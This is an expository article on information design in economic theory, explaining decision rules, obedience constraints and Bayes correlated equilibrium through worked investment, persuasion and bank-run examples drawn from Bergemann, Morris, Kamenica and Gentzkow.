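# Decision Rules and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium in Information Design

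## What problem is the framework meant to solve?

Information design is a branch of economic theory that studies how far one party can influence what others do by deciding only what they learn, without changing their options or the rewards attached to each option. For example, a bank regulator might decide how finely to report the results of a stress test, or a government with no money to subsidise investors might commission market studies for them. The party that chooses the information is called the sender (also the information designer or mediator), and anyone who acts on it is a receiver. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a general way of solving such problems, which treats the information and the behaviour it leads to as a single object called a decision rule.

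### One firm, two states

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, work with a firm that can invest or not invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays −1 if conditions are bad and x if they are good, where x lies between 0 and 1. With x = 0.55 the payoffs are these:

| | bad state (B) | good state (G) |
|---|---|---|
| invest | −1 | 0.55 |
| not invest | 0 | 0 |

The state θ is the unknown fact on which payoffs depend. The prior ψ gives the probability that everyone assigns to each state before learning anything. In the example, the two states are equally likely, so ψ(B) = ψ(G) = 1/2. Based on the prior alone, the expected payoff from investing is 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.225, so the firm stays out.

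A signal is anything the firm observes before it acts, and it is informative if its probability differs between the states. Suppose a consultant's report reads either "good" or "bad" and is correct four times in five, whichever state holds. Write π(s|θ) for the probability of signal s in state θ. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the firm's probabilities for the states after it has seen the signal:

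posterior on G after s = π(s|G)ψ(G) / [π(s|G)ψ(G) + π(s|B)ψ(B)].

After a "good" report this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

If the firm puts probability μ on the good state, investing yields μx − (1 − μ), which is at least zero exactly when μ ≥ 1/(1 + x). With x = 0.55 the threshold is 1/1.55, or about 0.645. The posterior after the consultant's "good" report is well above the threshold. A report that is right only three times in five raises the posterior only to 0.6, so the firm stays out, as it would with no report, even though it has learned something.

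Suppose a government wants as much investment as possible and can choose the report. If the report fully discloses the state, the firm invests half the time. The government can do better with a report that always reads "good" when the state is good and is designed to also read "good" in half of the cases where the state is bad. After a "good" report, the firm's posterior probability that the state is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which is still above the threshold, so the firm invests three-quarters of the time.

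The firm knows how the report works and discounts it correctly, so it isn't fooled. Its posterior is 2/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the prior of 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires of any signal. The firm gains 0.025 on average compared with having no report, although full disclosure would have gained it 0.275.

### The basic game and the information structure

The payoff table doesn't include what the firm knows. It is the same under the 80 per cent report, the 60 per cent report and the lopsided one, yet the firm behaves differently under each. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, therefore split a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of something that affects their payoffs, into two parts.

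The basic game G consists of each player's possible actions, the payoffs, the states and the prior. A player is anyone who acts, called a receiver when there is a sender. With several players, player i's payoff u_i(a, θ) depends on the profile a of everyone's actions and on the state θ.

The information structure S consists of the private signals each player might hold and a rule π that gives the probability of every combination of signals in each state. Only the pair (G, S) is a complete game. *Comparison of Information Structures* (Gossner 1996) had already studied information structures in their own right, ranking one as richer than another if, in every game of a broad class, the first can generate all the correlated behaviour that the second can.

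To predict what happens in (G, S), economists use Bayes Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which everyone's action is optimal given his signal and the others' strategies. A strategy β_i tells player i which action to take, or with what probabilities to mix actions, after each signal t_i. The strategies form an equilibrium if, for every player i, every signal t_i, every action a_i that he takes after t_i and every alternative a_i′,

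Σ u_i((a_i, a_−i), θ) β_−i(a_−i|t_−i) π((t_i, t_−i)|θ) ψ(θ) ≥ Σ u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ) β_−i(a_−i|t_−i) π((t_i, t_−i)|θ) ψ(θ).

The subscript −i means "everyone except i", and both sums run over the states, the others' signals and the others' actions. With only one firm, the condition reduces to the threshold of 0.645.

With two firms, a firm's signal also gives it evidence about what the other firm has seen and will therefore do. Bergemann and Morris add a second firm with the same payoffs as the first, and each firm's payoff changes by ε when both invest. Suppose ε = −0.3, as if the firms were competing for the same customers, and each firm's signal is correct 80% of the time. A firm with a "good" signal then expects 0.24 from investing if the other stays out.

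If the firms read the same report, a firm that sees "good" knows that the other has seen it too. If both plan to invest on a "good" report, each would earn 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.06, so that plan is not an equilibrium. If two consultants work independently, a firm with a "good" report sees only a 0.68 chance that the other has one too. Investing then earns 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.036, so the same plan is an equilibrium. Each firm's knowledge of the state is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what each can infer about the other.

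### Who moves when

The sender first commits to a rule for generating messages. The state is then drawn at random, and each receiver privately observes any signal he has from elsewhere, called his type and written t. The rule produces the messages, the receivers act on everything they have seen, and the payoffs follow.

Without commitment, the government would say "good" even after learning that the state was bad. The firm would foresee this, ignore the message, and stay out in both states. The lopsided report works only because the government fixes its rate of false positives in advance and the firm knows that rate.

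The sender never has to know the state, as long as the probabilities of her messages depend on it. Bergemann and Morris give the case of a doctor who does not know a patient's condition but can choose how accurate a diagnostic test to use. The government in the example could likewise commission a study with a known bias and never learn whether conditions were good.

The investment example relabels a story from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent, and the judge, who knows these rates, convicts 60 per cent of the time.

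To support the assumption that senders can commit, Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that due process obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They add that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its design was publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. They acknowledge that the legal example is incomplete, because the prosecutor must also control what evidence comes into existence, and an unexpected witness would upset his plan. Where the sender cannot commit at all, the results still give an upper limit on her gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives her a larger one.

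### Fixed rules, chosen information

Mechanism design, the older and better-known relative of information design, takes people's information as fixed and lets the designer write the rules. Bergemann and Morris (2016) compare the two problems in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*. In an auction, a mechanism designer might choose between first-price and second-price formats but cannot control what the bidders know, while an information designer takes the format as given and chooses what the bidders find out.

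*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007), his Nobel Prize lecture, illustrates the first kind of problem with a small example. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 dollars, and a buyer values it at 100 or 20. Each value is equally likely, and only its holder knows it. A mediator proposes that they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, at a price halfway between their values.

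A seller with value 0 earns 30 on average by reporting it honestly and 45 by claiming that it is 80, so the plan gives the seller a reason to lie. Myerson removes that reason by changing the prices and probabilities of trade, while leaving what each trader knows unchanged. When one trader is eager and the other reluctant, the sale now goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader a gain of 20. The seller then earns 33.33 on average by either report. In the investment example, by contrast, the payoffs of −1 and 0.55 stay fixed, and the government uses only the report.

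### Too many information structures

The sender cannot solve her problem by listing every information structure, working out the equilibrium under each and keeping the one she likes best, because there are infinitely many structures. Even with one firm and a report limited to the words "good" and "bad", every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 gives a different structure, with one number for the chance of "good" in each state. Reports can also use any number of words. With several receivers, the sender also chooses how their signals are correlated, and the case of the two consultants shows that this choice alone can create or destroy an equilibrium.

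An information structure can also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the two firms get no report and each gains an extra 0.3 when both invest. A firm then expects −0.225 from investing alone and 0.075 from investing with the other. There are three equilibria: both firms invest, neither invests, or each invests independently with probability 3/4.

The usual approach was to study a small family of information structures, such as no information and full information, or signals with normally distributed noise. But the best member of the family may be far from the best possible structure. In the investment example, no disclosure or full disclosure produces investment at most half the time, while the lopsided report produces it three quarters of the time. Published results have also depended on this restriction. Richard Clarke showed in 1983 that firms uncertain about a common feature of demand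 never find it optimal to share what they know. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, allowed a richer set of structures and found that the best choice for the firms can lie strictly between sharing nothing and sharing everything.

An outside analyst faces the same problem even when there is no sender, because the analyst can seldom observe what people know. Bergemann and Morris write that describing every equilibrium under every information structure "sounds daunting" but is often easier than solving for a single one. Mechanism design had faced a similar problem, with endlessly many mechanisms and many equilibria for each. Under the revelation principle, every equilibrium of every mechanism has an equivalent plan in which people report honestly to a mediator and follow the mediator's recommendations, which made the problem manageable.

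### Where the idea comes from

The idea of recommending actions to players is older than the idea of a sender who designs their information. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let players observe related private signals before they move, in games with no uncertainty about payoffs. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective also titled *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, discuss one of its examples. A device draws A, B or C with equal probability, and one player learns only whether it drew A and the other only whether it drew C. Each player's expected payoff is then 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium. Rosenthal coined the term "correlated equilibrium" in 1974. In the 1980s Myerson extended the idea to games with communication, where a mediator collects the players' private information and then advises each of them.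 Françoise Forges set out five competing definitions for games of incomplete information in 1993, and a mistake in that paper led Forges (2006) to re-examine some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*. In this tradition the mediator knew at most what the players collectively knew. In 2011 Kamenica and Gentzkow instead studied a sender whose signals depend on a state that the single receiver cannot see. Bergemann and Morris combined the two approaches, with many receivers and a mediator who can condition on the state. Their 2013 paper defined Bayes correlated equilibrium, a decision rule that everyone is willing to follow, for games with normally distributed uncertainty. Their two 2016 papers gave the general theory and its link to persuasion, and their 2019 survey brought the literature together as information design.

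## What is a decision rule, and when will receivers follow it?

Bergemann and Morris avoid the endless list of information structures by describing a plan through the actions it leads to. The government cares about a report reading "good" or "bad" only because the firm invests after one word and stays out after the other, so the report might as well read "invest" or "do not invest". A decision rule is a plan written in this form. As Bergemann and Morris define it, it is a function

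σ : T × Θ → Δ(A).

Here T is the set of type profiles, which are combinations of the signals that receivers already hold, and Θ is the set of states. A is the set of action profiles, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over A. For every type profile t and state θ, the rule gives a probability σ(a|t, θ) to each action profile a. An action profile is then drawn with these probabilities, and each receiver sees only the action selected for him.

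This definition lets the recommendations depend on the state and on everything the receivers know, which is why Bergemann and Morris call such a sender omniscient. If the receivers have no types, the rule is a table of probabilities σ(a|θ). For the single firm, the table is determined by p_B, the probability of recommending "invest" in the bad state, and p_G, the same probability in the good state. For two firms without types, the rule specifies a distribution over four action profiles in each state.

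### Information and behaviour in one table

As a decision rule, the lopsided report is p_B = 0.5 and p_G = 1. Multiplying by the prior gives the probability of each combination of state and action:

| | bad state (B) | good state (G) | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| not invest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the firm's behaviour. It invests half the time in the bad state and always in the good one. Dividing each row by its total gives the firm's beliefs. After "invest" it puts probability 2/3 on the good state, and after "do not invest" it is certain that the state is bad. Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, also split such a table into actions given the state and beliefs given the action.

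The firm's behaviour and beliefs come from the same table, so the sender cannot change the behaviour without changing the beliefs. If the government raises p_B from 0.5 to 0.6 to encourage more investment, the report recommends "invest" more often in the bad state, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence of the good state. The posterior after "invest" falls from 2/3 to 1/1.6 = 0.625, below the firm's threshold of 0.645, and the firm stops following the recommendation.

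### The obedience condition

A decision rule is obedient if no receiver can gain by departing from his recommendation while the others follow theirs. Formally, for every receiver i, every type t_i, every action a_i that the rule might recommend to him and every alternative a_i′,

Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) u_i(a, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ).

Here t combines receiver i's type t_i with the others' types t_−i, and a combines i's recommendation a_i with the others' recommendations a_−i. Both sums run over θ, t_−i and a_−i, which receiver i cannot see.

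The first three factors in each term multiply to a joint probability. ψ(θ) is the chance of the state, π is the chance of the types in that state, and σ is the chance that the rule then recommends a_i to receiver i and a_−i to the others. The last factor, u_i, is receiver i's payoff. The two sides differ only in this payoff, where a_i′ replaces a_i on the right. σ still contains a_i because the receiver heard that recommendation, and has whatever evidence it carries, even if he plays a_i′ instead.

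The example of two competing firms with independent consultants shows how other receivers' recommendations enter the sums. Suppose each firm hears "invest" whenever its own consultant reports "good". For a firm that hears "invest", the good state contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.55 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.124 to the left-hand sum and the bad state contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × (−1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = −0.106. The total is 0.018, and staying out gives 0, so the firm complies. A firm that hears "do not invest" would lose by investing, so it also complies and the rule is obedient. If the firms shared one consultant, the total for a firm that hears "invest" would be −0.03, and the rule would not be obedient.

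### Why obedience is linear

The receiver's decision depends on his posterior, and a posterior is a fraction. When receiver i holds type t_i and hears a_i, the probability he attaches to a particular state, set of others' types and set of others' recommendations is

ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) / D,

where D is the sum of the numerator over all values of a_−i, t_−i and θ. In words, D is the total probability that he holds t_i and hears a_i. His expected payoff from any action uses these fractions as weights.

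D is the same number in every term because it is already summed over a_−i, t_−i and θ. It is also the same on both sides of the comparison, because the receiver's beliefs depend on what he has heard and not on whether he then follows the recommendation. Multiplying both sides by D therefore gives the inequality above. If D is zero, the receiver never faces that combination of type and recommendation, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

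With independent consultants, D is the 0.5 chance that a firm hears "invest". Dividing the total of 0.018 by 0.5 gives 0.036, which is what the firm expects to earn after a good report. Obedience depends only on the sign, which is the same for both figures.

Once D is removed, each term contains σ exactly once, multiplied by payoffs, type probabilities and prior probabilities that the sender cannot change. Obedience is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the numbers σ(a|t, θ). The equilibrium condition for a chosen information structure is not linear, because it multiplies two sets of unknowns, the sender's signal probabilities and the receivers' strategies.

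Because the obedience constraints are linear, any average of two obedient rules is also obedient. Suppose the government secretly tosses a coin to choose between two obedient rules. A firm that hears "invest" does not know which rule the government used, but it would want to invest under either one, so it still wants to invest. Linearity also lets the sender find her best rule by linear programming, a method for maximising a linear objective under linear constraints.

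### Bayes correlated equilibrium and its outcome

A Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE, is a decision rule that satisfies obedience for a given basic game and information structure. If there is only one possible state and nobody holds private information, σ is a probability distribution over action profiles, and obedience becomes the condition that defines Aumann's correlated equilibrium. When the state is uncertain, recommendations can also depend on the state, even if no receiver knows it.

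The condition concerns one receiver deviating at a time, so Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, defines a rule as obedient when following the recommendations is an equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, which matters when the sender cannot choose which one the receivers play. Bergemann and Morris show that an omniscient sender who can choose the equilibrium can bring about a decision rule exactly when it is a BCE.

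The outcome of a decision rule is the joint distribution of states and actions that an outside observer would record, with the types summed out:

probability of (a, θ) = Σ_t σ(a|t, θ) π(t|θ) ψ(θ).

For the firm without types there is nothing to sum, and the table for the lopsided report is already an outcome. When nobody holds prior information, the definition can therefore start from the outcome. Doval and Eilat define a BCE as a joint distribution of actions and states. If ρ(a, θ) denotes the probability of action profile a together with state θ, the distribution must satisfy two conditions. Obedience becomes

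Σ ρ(a_i, a_−i, θ) [u_i((a_i, a_−i), θ) − u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ)] ≥ 0

for every receiver i and every pair of actions a_i and a_i′, with the sum over a_−i and θ. The probabilities of each state must also add up to the prior, so that Σ_a ρ(a, θ) = ψ(θ) for every θ.

The condition on the prior is needed because the sender can change the receivers' information but not the probabilities of the states. Without it, a distribution in which the state is always good and the firm always invests would qualify, since the firm wants to invest in the good state. But the government cannot change the prior probability of the good state, which is one half, so each column of the table must add up to 0.5. Dividing each entry of ρ by the prior probability of its state gives the decision rule: σ(a|θ) = ρ(a, θ)/ψ(θ).

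If receivers have types, the outcome alone does not determine whether a rule is obedient. For example, a firm that never invests produces the same outcome whether or not it has a private report. Without a report, staying out is optimal. But if the firm's report is right four times in five and the report is good, the firm would expect 0.24 from investing and would not follow a recommendation to stay out.

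### The investment triangle

For the firm without types, obedience comes down to one inequality for each recommendation. Not investing always pays 0, so a firm that hears "invest" is willing to comply if

½ p_B (−1) + ½ p_G x ≥ 0, or equivalently p_G ≥ p_B/x.

With x = 0.55, the probability of investment in the good state must be at least 1.82 times that in the bad state. A firm that hears "do not invest" is willing to stay out if

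½ (1 − p_B)(−1) + ½ (1 − p_G) x ≤ 0.

The second inequality never restricts the sender. Its left-hand side is what investing would contribute to the firm's payoff in the cases where it hears "do not invest". The corresponding sum for "invest" covers all the other cases, so the two sums add up to the payoff from investing on the prior alone, which is −0.225. If the "invest" sum is at least zero, the "do not invest" sum is at most −0.225, and the firm strictly prefers to stay out when it hears "do not invest". By the same argument, if the firm would invest without any report, only the recommendation to stay out would need to be persuasive.

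The remaining constraints are p_G ≥ p_B/0.55 and the requirement that both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With p_B on the horizontal axis and p_G on the vertical axis, the obedient rules form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.55, 1). This triangle covers 27.5 per cent of the unit square of all possible rules.

At (0, 0), the firm never invests, which is what it does with no information. The consultant who is right three times in five produces the same point, because the firm ignores that report. At (0, 1), the firm has complete information and invests only when conditions are good. At (0.55, 1), it has partial information. The report recommends investment whenever conditions are good and 55 per cent of the time when they are bad, so the probability that conditions are good after an "invest" recommendation is 1/1.55, exactly the threshold.

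On the same graph, the lopsided report from the investment example is on the top edge at (0.5, 1). The 80 per cent consultant is in the interior at (0.2, 0.8), because 0.8 is well above the minimum p_G of 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36. Turning the 60 per cent consultant's "good" into "invest" would give the rule (0.4, 0.6), which is outside the triangle because p_G would have to be at least 0.73.

Any point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so the government could reproduce the behaviour under the 80 per cent consultant by giving no information 20 per cent of the time, disclosing the state fully about 44 per cent of the time, and using the partial report for the remaining 36 per cent.

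The sum ½(0.55 p_G − p_B) in the "invest" condition is also the firm's expected payoff from following the rule. It is 0.275 at (0, 1) and zero along the sloping edge from (0, 0) to (0.55, 1). A rule on that edge may give the firm a lot of information but leave it no better off than if it had none.

### Actions that the rule never recommends

Obedience requires the recommended action to be at least as good as every alternative, including actions that the rule never recommends. Bergemann and Morris extend the example with a small investment, which pays −0.5 in the bad state and y in the good state, where y lies between x/2 and x. If y is 0.4, the small investment loses 0.05 on average under the prior, so an uninformed firm still stays out.

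Consider rules that recommend only the full investment or none. A firm that hears "invest" must now also prefer the full investment to the small one:

0.55 p_G − p_B ≥ 0.4 p_G − 0.5 p_B, or equivalently p_B ≤ 0.3 p_G.

The right-hand corner of the triangle moves from (0.55, 1) to (0.3, 1). Under the lopsided report, a firm that hears "invest" would expect 0.033 from the full investment and 0.1 from the small one, so it would make the small investment instead of following the recommendation.

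This example also shows why the receiver's choice has to come after he hears the recommendation. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) contrasts standard obedience with a weaker "coarse" condition, which considers only departures to one fixed action, averaged over everything the receiver might hear. The lopsided report meets the coarse condition even when the small investment is available. Following it earns the firm 0.025 on average, while always staying out earns 0, always investing a little earns −0.05 and always investing fully earns −0.225. The report fails standard obedience because the firm does better by following "do not invest" and replacing only "invest" with the small investment. With two actions and no types, the two conditions are equivalent, since a fixed action differs from only one of the two recommendations.

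### The sender's preferences do not matter for feasibility

The obedience inequalities depend on the receivers' payoffs, the prior and the probabilities of the types, but not on the sender's payoff, so the set of BCE is the same whatever the sender wants. A government that wants as much investment as possible and one that wants as little as possible choose different points in the same triangle.

In another version of the example, Bergemann and Morris replace the firm with a bank depositor and the government with a regulator who wants to prevent a run. Staying pays the depositor −1 if the bank is insolvent and y if it is solvent, while running pays 0. If ρ_B and ρ_G are the probabilities of running in the bad and the good state, obedience requires ρ_B ≥ 1 − y + yρ_G. The probability of staying is one minus the probability of running, so this is the investment condition p_B ≤ x p_G with y in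 place of x. A rival who wanted the bank to fail and could choose the depositor's information would choose from the same set of rules.

We can therefore work out the set before specifying an objective, or when there is no sender. The sender's preferences matter only when she picks a rule from the set.

### A recommendation is not an order

"Obedience" is voluntary, because the sender cannot force receivers to follow a recommendation. In the model of Kamenica and Gentzkow, the receiver sees how the sender designed the signal, observes the result, updates by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action is best for him. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a signal "straightforward" if each of its possible results is an action and the receiver chooses that action in equilibrium. A result labeled "invest" gives the receiver evidence, and he would get the same evidence if the label were "good" or a green light.

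With a single receiver, following an obedient rule is never worse for him than having no information. For any fixed action, adding up the obedience inequalities that compare it with each possible recommendation shows that his payoff from following the rule is at least his payoff from always taking that action.

At (0.55, 1), the firm is indifferent between investing and not investing after "invest". Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little here, because the government can make the firm strictly prefer to invest by lowering p_B from 0.55 to 0.54. That raises the posterior after "invest" to 0.649 and lowers the overall probability of investment by only half a percentage point.

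The firm's posterior already includes everything it can infer from the recommendation and from knowing the rule, so it could not learn more about the state by reasoning further. Bergemann and Morris describe the government as obfuscating the state, which is accurate in comparison with full disclosure, but the firm still has more information than it would with no report.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives other examples where partial information changes behaviour even though everyone is rational and understands how the information arises. A school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy traffic information.

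But a firm may have information from another source, and the rule must then account for it. Suppose the firm's own consultant, who is right four times in five, reports that conditions are bad, so the firm puts probability 0.2 on the good state before hearing from the government. If the government's lopsided report, drawn independently given the state, then reads "invest", the probability rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, and the firm stays out.

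## Why do obedient decision rules cover everything that information can achieve?

Instead of recommending that each firm invest or stay out, a government could publish a detailed forecast, grade conditions on a scale of one to a hundred, or brief each firm in private. In Theorem 1 of their 2016 paper, Bergemann and Morris prove that obedient recommendations can bring about any behaviour that these methods can.

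To state the theorem we need a general description of what a sender can send. A communication rule consists of a set of possible messages for each receiver and a probability φ(m|t, θ) for every combination m of messages, given the types t and the state θ. Receiver i knows his type t_i and his message m_i, and he takes action a_i with probability b_i(a_i|t_i, m_i). Messages and strategies together produce a decision rule:

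σ(a|t, θ) = Σ_m φ(m|t, θ) × b_1(a_1|t_1, m_1) × … × b_n(a_n|t_n, m_n).

For given types and a given state, the formula sums, over all message combinations, the probability that the sender sends that combination and the receivers respond by playing a. As Bergemann and Morris state the theorem in their 2019 survey, σ is a BCE if and only if some communication rule and some Bayes Nash equilibrium of the game with those extra messages together produce it.

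The "only if" half limits what information can achieve. No report, however detailed, can lead the firm to always invest in the good state and invest 60 per cent of the time in the bad state, because that rule lies outside the investment triangle. The "if" half means that every point inside the triangle results from some report.

### Turning three messages into two recommendations

Suppose the government grades conditions as "high", "middle" or "low". In the good state it sends "high" or "middle" with probability ½ each. In the bad state it sends "middle" with probability 0.2 and "low" otherwise. The table shows the firm's position after each message when x = 0.55. The last column is the payoff from investing multiplied by the probability of each case, so the firm invests if it is positive and doesn't if it is negative.

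| message | probability with B | probability with G | posterior on G | total from investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1375 |
| middle | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.714 | 0.0375 |
| low | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| high or middle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.175 |

The firm invests after "high" and "middle", because both posteriors are above its threshold of 0.645, and stays out after "low". Suppose the government instead says "invest" whenever it would have said "high" or "middle", and "do not invest" whenever it would have said "low". The posterior after "invest" is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, so the firm still invests in the same cases. The resulting decision rule is p_B = 0.2, p_G = 1, on the top edge of the triangle.

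The total for the merged message, 0.175, is the sum of the totals for "high" and "middle". Neither total is negative, because the firm would not have invested otherwise, so their sum cannot be negative either. The general proof applies the same addition to any number of messages and receivers.

### From signals to recommendations

Take any communication rule and any equilibrium of the game it creates. Suppose receiver i holds type t_i, sees message m_i and takes action a_i with positive probability. Equilibrium requires that no alternative a_i′ would be better:

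Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) φ(m|t, θ) b_−i(a_−i|t_−i, m_−i) [u_i((a_i, a_−i), θ) − u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ)] ≥ 0.

The sum is over the state and the others' types, messages and actions, none of which the receiver can see. The factor b_−i is the product of the others' strategies.

Multiply this inequality by b_i(a_i|t_i, m_i), the probability that he responds to m_i with a_i. If he never does, both sides become zero, so the inequality now holds for every message he might see. Then add up the inequalities for all his messages, keeping t_i, a_i and a_i′ fixed. The messages now appear only in the product of φ with everyone's strategies, and summing that product over all message combinations gives σ(a|t, θ), by the definition of σ. What remains is

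Σ ψ(θ) π(t|θ) σ(a|t, θ) [u_i((a_i, a_−i), θ) − u_i((a_i′, a_−i), θ)] ≥ 0,

summed over θ, t_−i and a_−i. This is the obedience condition, so σ is a BCE.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used the same step for games without uncertainty about payoffs. He assumed that, given his information, no player could get a higher expected payoff from another action. He then multiplied each of these inequalities by the probability of the information and added them up, which proves that the distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

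Multiplying by b_i also covers receivers who randomise. If the government raises the probability of "middle" in the bad state from 0.2 to 0.275, the posterior after "middle" is exactly at the threshold. The firm is then indifferent, and in one equilibrium it tosses a coin to decide whether to invest. The decision rule is p_G = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and p_B = 0.275 × 0.5 = 0.1375. The government can produce the same behaviour by tossing the coin itself and giving the firm the result as a recommendation.

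The proof adds up messages separately for each type because the same message can lead two types to different actions. Suppose the firm has its own consultant, who is right four times in five, and the government then publishes the lopsided report. If both report "good", the firm's posterior is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 and it invests. If its consultant reported "bad", the firm does not invest even when the government reports "good". The matching decision rule recommends "invest" to one type and "do not invest" to the other, so σ must be able to depend on t.

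The decision rule must also be able to depend on θ, because messages do. Bergemann and Morris concede in their 2013 paper that a mediator who knows the state, when no player does, seems "contrived" as a starting point for a solution concept. They keep the assumption because it gives exactly the set of outcomes that can arise under some information structure. A mediator who knew only what the players know could not reproduce the effect of a market study that tells firms something new.

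### Why merging works

A receiver's expected payoff from an action is the sum of his payoffs in the different states, weighted by his posterior, so the difference between the expected payoffs from two actions is linear in the posterior. If investing is at least as good as staying out at posteriors of 1 and 0.714, it is therefore at least as good at any weighted average of the two. The posterior after the merged message is such an average. "High" accounts for 0.25 of the 0.6 probability of an "invest" recommendation and "middle" for 0.35, so the posterior is (0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.714)/0.6 = 0.833.

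With several receivers, each receiver's posterior also includes beliefs about what the others will do. Suppose that two firms each gain an extra 0.3 when both invest, and that the government draws one of the three messages separately for each firm, with the original probabilities. If both firms invest after "high" and "middle", a firm that sees "middle" expects the other to invest for certain in the good state and with probability 0.2 in the bad one. Its total from investing is 0.25 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.1185. After "high" the total is 0.2125, and after a merged "invest" it is 0.331, which is again the sum of the two. The government can merge both firms' messages at once because a firm's payoff depends on what the other does, not on which message prompted it.

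Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, work out how much of this depends on linear payoffs. They show that for a single receiver without private information, whose choice depends only on his posterior, recommendations are enough if and only if, for each action, the posteriors at which it is optimal form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. For the firm, the two sets are the intervals from 0 to 0.645 and from 0.645 to 1, and both are convex.

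The argument can fail when a receiver values certainty for its own sake. Murra-Anton and colleagues consider an action worth ¼ − p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of two states. The action is worth zero at p = ½ and more as the receiver becomes surer either way. Suppose the only alternative is worth 0.1 at every p. The receiver then prefers the action at p = 0.1 and at p = 0.9, where it is worth 0.16. If the sender merges two equally likely messages that lead to these posteriors, the receiver's posterior becomes ½ and he switches to the alternative. The principle holds when payoffs are linear in the posterior, and also for some payoffs that curve with it, as long as the set of posteriors at which each action is best stays convex.

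### What the merge throws away

A firm that hears "invest" no longer knows whether the government would have said "high" or "middle". It used to be certain of the good state after "high" and fairly confident after "middle", and now its posterior is 0.833 in both cases. The firm loses nothing by this in the investment game, because it would have invested after either message. It earns 0.175 on average with either form of report.

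Merging the messages could change the firm's decision in a different game. If x were 0.3, the firm's threshold would be 1/1.3, or 0.769. The firm would then invest a quarter of the time under the three-message report, only after "high", but 60 per cent of the time under the merged report. So the two reports are interchangeable only for the payoffs used in the conversion.

An extra action can have the same effect. Suppose the firm can also make the small investment, which pays −0.5 in the bad state and 0.4 in the good one. After "high" the firm still prefers the full investment, but after "middle" the small one is worth 0.143 and the full one 0.107. The government must now relabel the two messages as recommendations of different actions, because if it merged them, the firm would make the full investment after both.

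The sender therefore never needs more messages for a receiver than that receiver has actions. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) uses this when the sender has a fixed number of signals. If two signals lead to the same action, the sender can drop one and send the other in its place, so that each remaining signal leads to a different action.

The merge also hides the reasons for an action. Someone who sees only a record of states and investments cannot tell whether a firm was certain in some cases and barely persuaded in others, or always moderately confident.

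### From recommendations to signals

For the converse, we need to find messages and an equilibrium that produce a given obedient rule σ. Let the messages be the recommended actions, drawn with probabilities σ(a|t, θ), and let each receiver take the action named in his message. These strategies produce σ by construction, so it remains only to check that they are an equilibrium.

If a receiver with type t_i sees a_i and expects the others to follow their messages, they compare a_i with an alternative a_i′ through the same sum as in the obedience condition. Since σ is obedient, that sum is never negative, so following the messages is an equilibrium. In the lecture slides *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Oyama (2023) proves both directions for receivers without types. He leaves out any action that the rule never recommends, which avoids the question of how a receiver would react to a message that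 is never sent.

This construction makes the theorem useful to a sender. She can choose the decision rule she likes best and then, as Bergemann and Morris put it in 2013, "reverse engineer" an information structure that leads to it. Many structures can lead to the same rule. The three-message report and the two-message report both produce the point (0.2, 1), as would a report that split "middle" into ten finer grades, provided the firm still wanted to invest after each.

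### Some equilibrium, not the only one

The theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium produces σ, which Oyama calls partial implementation. Consider again the two firms that each gain an extra 0.3 when both invest, and suppose that in every state, the government tells both to invest. This rule is obedient, so an equilibrium produces it. But the message carries no information, so the firms have the same three equilibria as with no report, including the one in which neither invests.

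Whitmeyer points out that converting a communication rule into recommendations may also fail to preserve the original rule's other equilibria, and may create new ones. This matters to a sender who cannot count on her preferred equilibrium. With a single receiver, the only issue is how he breaks ties.

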